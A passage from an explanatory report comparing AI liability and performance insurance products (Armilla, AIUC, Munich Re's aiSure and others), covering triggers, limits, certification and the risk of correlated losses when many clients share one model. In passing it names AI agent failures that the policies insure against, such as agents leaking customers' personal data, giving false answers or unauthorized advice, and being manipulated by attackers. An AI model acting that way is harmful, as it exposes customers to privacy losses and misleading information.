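A different policy may cover cyber losses. In February 2026, Armilla and Chaucer launched Vanguard AI, which pairs Armilla's liability policy with cyber and technology E&O cover from Chaucer. Chaucer's cover pays first for breaches, ransomware and system outages, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. The two firms agreed in advance how to divide losses, which should reduce disputes over cases such as an attacker manipulating a chatbot.

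### AIUC's agent policy and the ElevenLabs case

AIUC's policy is also liability insurance, but specifically for AI agents. When the company launched, Insurance Journal reported that it offered AI vendors and their customers cover for agent failures. Fortune (2025) gave the examples of a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. Why You Should Join, a newsletter about startups, adds intellectual property claims and faulty actions with software tools.

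Buyers seem to choose which of these risks to insure. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, companies specify their top three to five risks and buy cover for those. So a company's agent could pass AIUC's tests for data leaks even though the company's insurance covers only false answers.

ElevenLabs is the best-known customer, but it has not announced its policy's limit, exclusions or wording. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and the company cited giving a customer incorrect information as an example of a risk that businesses can now insure. TBPN Digest lists financial losses from hallucinations, data leakage and unauthorized advice.

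It is also unclear whose losses the policy covers. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million voice agents, and many of them work for its customers. Limebear, writing for ElevenLabs in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, says that certification unlocked insurance for the agents that customers deploy. This could mean that the policy insures those customers, that it protects ElevenLabs if they sue, or that customers can now buy their own policies.

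### What an AIUC-1 certificate provides

If Lloyd's insures customers who use a certified agent, as Stan reports, that shop would benefit. But most other accounts suggest that the certificate doesn't include insurance. Limebear says a company that passes the audit receives a report, a certificate and a badge for its marketing. According to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), AIUC works with large insurers to provide a policy for companies that meet its standard.

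According to Why You Should Join, AIUC sells the certificate and a policy as a bundle, which may explain why the two are confused. ElevenLabs encourages its customers to certify their own agents, and Immobiliare.it, an Italian property platform, did so in four weeks. The platform's own certificate would have been less useful if ElevenLabs' certificate had already insured every customer.

Certification appears to affect whether a company can get insurance and at what price, as Insurance Journal reported of AIUC's audits. A certified company still needs to buy a policy, and its customers have direct protection only if that policy includes them.

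### Two incidents

Two hypothetical incidents show how much the trigger matters. In the first, a vendor guarantees that its system will err in at most 1% of 100,000 decisions, or 1,000 times. It errs in 1.5%, or 1,500 times. The 500 excess errors cost the client $200 each, or $100,000 in total, and nobody sues.

aiSure suits this case well. If the vendor promised to pay for each excess error, it owes the client $100,000 and Munich Re covers the cost. If the client had built the system itself, the user form could pay the client directly. But the wording could change the amount. A guarantee that paid for every error once the rate passed 1% would cost $300,000, while one that allowed a margin of half a percentage point would cost nothing.

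Armilla's warranty would probably pay as well, but under the 2024 terms a customer whose model cost $60,000 a year could recover at most $60,000. The customer would get nothing if the extra errors began because the vendor had changed the model.

The liability policies from Armilla and AIUC would probably pay nothing, because no third party has made a claim. The client could change this by demanding its $100,000 in writing, since many liability policies treat a written demand as a claim. The insurer might then refuse to pay under an exclusion for liabilities that the vendor took on by contract. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* tells vendors to check whether such an exclusion in their technology E&O policy leaves their customer guarantees uninsured. An AI liability policy is also worth checking for this gap.

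In the second incident, the system makes 800 errors in 100,000 decisions, a rate of 0.8%, which is 200 fewer errors than the guarantee allows. But one of them is a false answer that leads to a $2 million lawsuit. It counts the same in the error rate as a $200 mistake, though it costs 10,000 times as much.

A simple performance guarantee pays nothing here, because the system did as well as the vendor promised. Liability insurance is a better fit because it is triggered by the claim, however well the system performed on average. AIUC's policy would probably pay if it covered this agent and the company had chosen to insure against false answers.

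Armilla's liability policy would probably pay under the wider 2026 scope. Under the trigger that the Financial Times described in 2025, payment would depend on the error rate Armilla had predicted in its assessment. If it had predicted 0.5%, an actual rate of 0.8% would count as underperformance, even though it met the vendor's guarantee. If it had predicted 1%, the insurer could refuse to pay.

Munich Re might also pay for the lawsuit under a broader contract. Its vendor form can cover clients' legal liabilities directly related to AI errors, and the aiSure range includes cover for liabilities from hallucinations, discrimination and intellectual property infringement. The client would need to check whether the contract covers a lawsuit on its own or only after the system has missed its guaranteed figure. Munich Re and Armilla both sell cover for both kinds of incident, so the choice between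 them depends more on the contract than on the usual description of Munich Re as a guarantor and Armilla as a liability insurer.

### How many kinds of failure each product covers

Of the 55 AI threats that Leung and colleagues studied, AIUC publicly claims to cover 44, Armilla claims to cover 30 under its liability policy, and Munich Re claims to cover 12 under aiSure. AIUC's list includes everything on Armilla's, and Armilla's includes everything on Munich Re's.

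These counts are based on public claims, not contracts. Three people coded each pairing independently and chose the more cautious code if they couldn't agree. But if a seller used a general phrase such as "AI Agent Failure", they counted every threat the phrase could plausibly include. A company can raise its count by using broader marketing language, so a high count doesn't show that its insurers would pay.

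The list of threats also favours products for AI agents. Of the 14 threats that AIUC claims to cover and Armilla doesn't, nine come from one group about agent "skills", which are add-ons that give agents new abilities. Counting that group as one threat would have made the gap much smaller.

The counts don't account for triggers either. aiSure has the lowest count of the three, but it would be the best choice for the $100,000 loss from excess errors, because the two liability policies would probably pay nothing for it.

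In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, but there is no public claim that AIUC, Armilla's liability policy or aiSure covers it. Insurers claim that seven products cover model drift, for which the researchers found no recorded incidents. A model that slowly gets worse may still cost its owner a great deal without causing an event that a newspaper would report.

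## Who carries the losses, who works together and who else competes

Armilla advertises coverage of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million, with outside insurers providing the money for both. Munich Re's policy with the insurer Mosaic pays up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars.

### The money behind the three products

Armilla has offered its $25 million limit per organization since January 2026. Chaucer, which has confirmed its role, leads the Lloyd's underwriters who would pay claims. Armilla also names the insurers Axis Capital and Convex as backers. The evidence for these two comes mainly from Armilla, though Leung and colleagues also list Axis.

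Many buyers could recover much less than $25 million. Armilla AI describes that figure as an aggregate limit, the most the policy pays for all claims together, and offers at most $5 million per model. A retailer whose only chatbot caused $20 million of losses could recover no more than $5 million. To collect $25 million, it would need losses of at least $5 million from each of five models.

Munich Re, which can pay aiSure claims with its own capital, added a second way to sell the cover in February 2026. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that Mosaic's cyber specialists underwrite and market the new policy, while Munich Re contributes technical expertise and analysis. Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance team, said the deal brings aiSure's expertise "to the reinsurance side". That suggests Mosaic owes the client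 any payout and Munich Re takes on some of Mosaic's losses, but Mixides doesn't say how much. The policy's limit is 15 million in each of three currencies, so a policy in euros can pay considerably more than one in Canadian dollars.

Mosaic can also build on Munich Re's experience. Dennis Bertram, its head of AI underwriting, said in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* that there is already claims experience with this type of cover. Outsiders can't check that experience, but it still gives Mosaic an advantage over Armilla and AIUC, whose liability policies are much newer.

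AIUC has disclosed the least about who would pay. It advertised policies that cover up to $50 million in losses and said "the world's most trusted insurers" backed them, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Stan's account of Lovable's certification places the insurance at Lloyd's. TBPN Digest mentions only traditional insurers.

A buyer should ask for the insurers' names and financial strength ratings, because the insurers' finances matter more than the startup's. The insurers would still owe valid claims if AIUC or Armilla went bankrupt, but the client might have little protection if an insurer failed. Leung and colleagues note that several AI products are surplus-lines policies, which come from insurers without an ordinary state licence. The US state funds that pay failed insurers' claims usually don't cover such policies.

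### What a limit measures

A limit is the most an insurer will pay on one policy, and a company can advertise a high limit without having sold much insurance. Suppose one seller advertises $50 million but sells only 20 policies, each with a $1 million limit, so its insurers could owe at most $20 million. Another seller advertises $15 million but sells 40 policies with $5 million limits, so its insurers could owe up to $200 million, ten times as much.

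AIUC's $50 million limit doesn't mean it is twice the size of Armilla. To compare them, an outsider would need the number of policies sold, their limits and the premiums clients paid. Neither company gave those figures when it announced its limit.

The coverage limits are large enough for many claims against a company that uses a chatbot, but small compared with the biggest claims against AI developers. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated, S&P Global reported. That is 30 times AIUC's limit.

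Venture funding mostly pays for staff, software and testing, while the insurers provide the money for claims. According to Goldman, the technology investor Nat Friedman led the round that raised AIUC's first $15 million, and the other investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

AIUC has reportedly raised $40 million, but the evidence is weak. The figure comes from *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a September 22 post by a governance adviser in Sydney who cites a podcast interview with Kvist. Neely names no investors and doesn't say whether the $40 million includes the earlier $15 million. It would be a mistake to treat the figure as a new $40 million round until AIUC or an investor confirms it.

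### The partnerships

Armilla's closest partner is Chaucer, which has worked with it since the Lloyd's Lab. Tom Graham, Chaucer's head of partnership and innovation, said the two firms had "co-developed" the liability policy, according to InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance*. Chaucer seems to have helped design the product as well as provide capital for it.

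Chaucer and Armilla AI published matching announcements of Vanguard AI, their combined cyber and AI product (Armilla AI, *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI*, 2026). Chaucer's earlier cyber policy, Vanguard, had limits of up to $15 million for cyber liability and $30 million for cyber property damage (Insurance Journal, 2025), but those limits may not apply to the combined product.

Chaucer backs both policies in Vanguard AI, so it has less reason than two unrelated insurers to argue that the other policy should pay. But it could also have to pay twice for one incident. For example, an attacker might steal data through a chatbot and also make the chatbot mislead customers, which could lead to claims under both policies.

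Two other partners help Armilla reach customers but don't add insurance capacity. Trustible and Armilla AI (2025) announced in October 2025 that they would combine Trustible's software for managing AI risks with Armilla's insurance, mainly for regulated industries. One80 Intermediaries, the broker behind the 2024 term sheet, developed its warranty cover with Armilla, according to InsurTech Insights' *One80 Launches Pioneering AI Warranty Coverage in Partnership with Armilla AI*.

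Munich Re can reach customers through the Google Cloud Risk Protection Program, which sells cyber insurance linked to Google's cloud services. Munich Re has taken part since the programme began in 2021, and Leung and colleagues also list Beazley and Chubb as insurers. The programme added an AI endorsement in May 2025, but its public materials don't name individual AI failures, so the researchers coded the cover as silent for each threat. A Google customer would need to check the policy wording before relying on the cover for a chatbot's false answers.

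Chubb participates even though it has also filed AI exclusions for ordinary liability policies. An insurer can reasonably do both, since it may want to carry AI risk only where it has priced it.

Armilla, Munich Re and AIUC have no publicly known direct ties. Leung and colleagues' product list shows no joint product and no insurer shared by any two of them. But indirect ties are quite possible. The same Lloyd's syndicate could back both Armilla and AIUC, and the insurers behind either company could buy reinsurance from Munich Re. The same capital could then have to cover a failure that affected clients of two competing sellers.

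### The other startups and the established insurers

At least eight other companies sell some form of affirmative AI cover or say they will.

| Seller | Product | What is different about it |
|---|---|---|
| Testudo | AI liability insurance with Lloyd's backing | Aims at mid-sized companies |
| Vouch | AI insurance with Corix, a division of Hiscox | Specializes in technology startups |
| Klaimee | A certificate and liability insurance for AI agents | Promises results within 24 hours |
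| Harbor | Monitoring software and insurance for AI agents | Checks agents' decisions while they run |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability insurance, launched in March 2026 | Aims at small businesses |
| Coalition | AI cover within its cyber policy | Also helps clients respond to deepfakes |
| AXA XL | A generative AI endorsement, introduced in October 2024 | Extends a cyber policy |
| Apollo | Liability insurance for autonomous systems and agents | Has a vehicle insurance programme for Uber with the broker Marsh |

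Klaimee is the closest to AIUC but works much faster. According to *Klaimee*, a profile on the website of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, the two-person company sets a price by scanning public information about an agent, asking 30 questions about how the client manages it, and running more than 100 test attacks. AIUC's process usually takes weeks and uses thousands of prompts.

A hundred tests can catch an agent that fails often, but they are not much use for finding rare failures. An agent that fails in 3% of attacks would still pass all 100 independent tests about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). If it then faced 10,000 similar attacks, it would fail about 300 times. Klaimee can price for this uncertainty, but a customer shouldn't assume that a quick certificate means the same as a longer audit.

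Harbor finds all the agents a company runs, measures the risk of each, and blocks decisions that break the company's rules. It measures an agent again whenever its model, tools or data change, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). This addresses a weakness of annual and quarterly tests and gives Harbor a chance to prevent a loss instead of only paying for it.

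Harbor raised its $10 million from Base10 Partners, Abstract and 8VC. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the company wants to put its own money behind the remaining risk, but two $5 million claims would use up the funding round. Harbor will need an insurer or much more capital to sell policies on the scale of Armilla's, and Insurance Journal named no insurer behind it.

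The established cyber insurers may be stronger competitors than the other startups, because they already have clients and can add AI cover to an existing policy. Coalition publicly claims that its AI endorsement covers 41 of Leung and colleagues' 55 threats, close to AIUC's 44. Its deepfake endorsement also addresses a common problem that the providers of the three main products don't claim to cover. That endorsement pays for the response to a deepfake, but the client may need a separate crime policy to recover stolen money. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after fraudsters imitated its finance chief on a video call. Without a crime policy, a client defrauded in the same way could have its response costs paid but still have to bear the $25 million loss.

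In September 2026, AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM published a report on four kinds of AI loss: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Each may involve different policies, but AXA XL did not specify which ones (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). The two companies also warned that ordinary computer logs may not show what an AI system did. A company that wants to make a claim should therefore keep records of prompts, responses and tool calls, whichever insurer it chooses.

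### When many clients depend on one model

The outage in AXA XL's report points to the hardest problem for all these insurers, which is that many clients could have losses at the same time. Insurers normally rely on losses happening at different times. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a $5 million limit and a 1% chance per year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. The insurer would pay an average of $5 million a year (100 × 1% × $5 million).

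If the losses are independent, the insurer has none in about 37% of years and exactly one in another 37%. It would have six or more, costing at least $30 million, only about once in 1,900 years. So $25 million would almost always cover every claim.

Now suppose all 100 clients depend on the same underlying model, which either works or fails for all of them at once. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99% of years and $500 million in the other 1%. If it had set aside $25 million, it could pay only five cents of each dollar it owed.

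The insurer could instead keep $500 million available, but if investors wanted an 8% yearly return for putting that money at risk, they would need $40 million a year. Adding the average claims of $5 million gives a premium of about $450,000 per client, before expenses. With independent losses and $25 million of capital, the same calculation gives only $70,000. Few companies would pay $450,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $5 million.

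Finding more clients wouldn't solve this. Adding clients steadies an insurer's results when their losses are independent, but if another 100 clients used the same model, the worst year would cost $1 billion.

A good claims record could also be misleading. The insurer has a 92% chance of going eight years without a claim with the shared model, but only about a 1 in 3,100 chance with independent losses. Eight years without a claim would therefore be strong evidence that independent losses were rarer than expected, but would provide very little evidence about the risk of a shared failure.

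Real failures will usually be less extreme, because clients use different models and use them for different things. If 40 of the 100 clients used the failed model and a quarter of those had full losses, the insurer would owe $50 million, which is still ten times what it owes in an average year.

Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only new insurance problem in their study. Insurers know how to handle disasters such as hurricanes, which have a recognized start and a measurable strength, but an AI failure may have neither. For example, a model update could cause false answers to only certain questions, or a regulator could order a model off the market. The researchers found no public product that covers the combined losses across many policyholders, although an individual policy might still pay its own client.

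They compare six possible remedies, in the order they expect them to develop:

1. **Promises from AI providers.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud already agree to protect customers against some intellectual property claims. They are unlikely to accept unlimited liability for everything customers do with their models.
2. **Backup models.** A client can arrange to switch to another provider. This reduces the shared risk only if the backup is ready to do the work.
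3. **Insurers owned by their clients.** Companies in one industry could pay for routine losses together and buy reinsurance for extreme ones.
4. **A reinsurance pool.** Insurers could share very large losses, as they do for terrorism, but they would need to agree on which AI users belong in the pool.
5. **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors would earn interest and lose money if a specified AI disaster happened. The difficulty is choosing the trigger, since a long outage might cause few insured losses while a subtle error caused many.
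6. **A government backstop.** The government could pay losses above some very high amount, as the United States does for terrorism. This could provide the most money, but legislators may not act until after a disaster.

The researchers see the first two already forming. They also expect insurers to reduce their own exposure by setting lower limits for failures at a shared AI provider or excluding such failures altogether. This would protect the insurers but leave clients uninsured for some of the largest incidents, so buyers should check for these clauses at each renewal.

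Existing limits help only a little. Armilla's $5 million cap per model limits what one client can recover, but 100 clients could still claim over systems built on the same underlying model. Munich Re caps each aiSure guarantee and gets regular performance reports, which might reveal a problem early. The capped payments could still add up to a very large sum if a shared model failed suddenly.

AIUC's founders have proposed something similar to the third remedy for the companies that build the models. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Kvist and Trout, 2026) argues for a mutual insurer owned by its clients. It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Members would understand each other's technology better than most outside insurers could, and would have their own money at stake. But only a handful of frontier AI companies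 exist, so a mutual could not spread a catastrophic loss very widely and would still need outside capital to pay for it.
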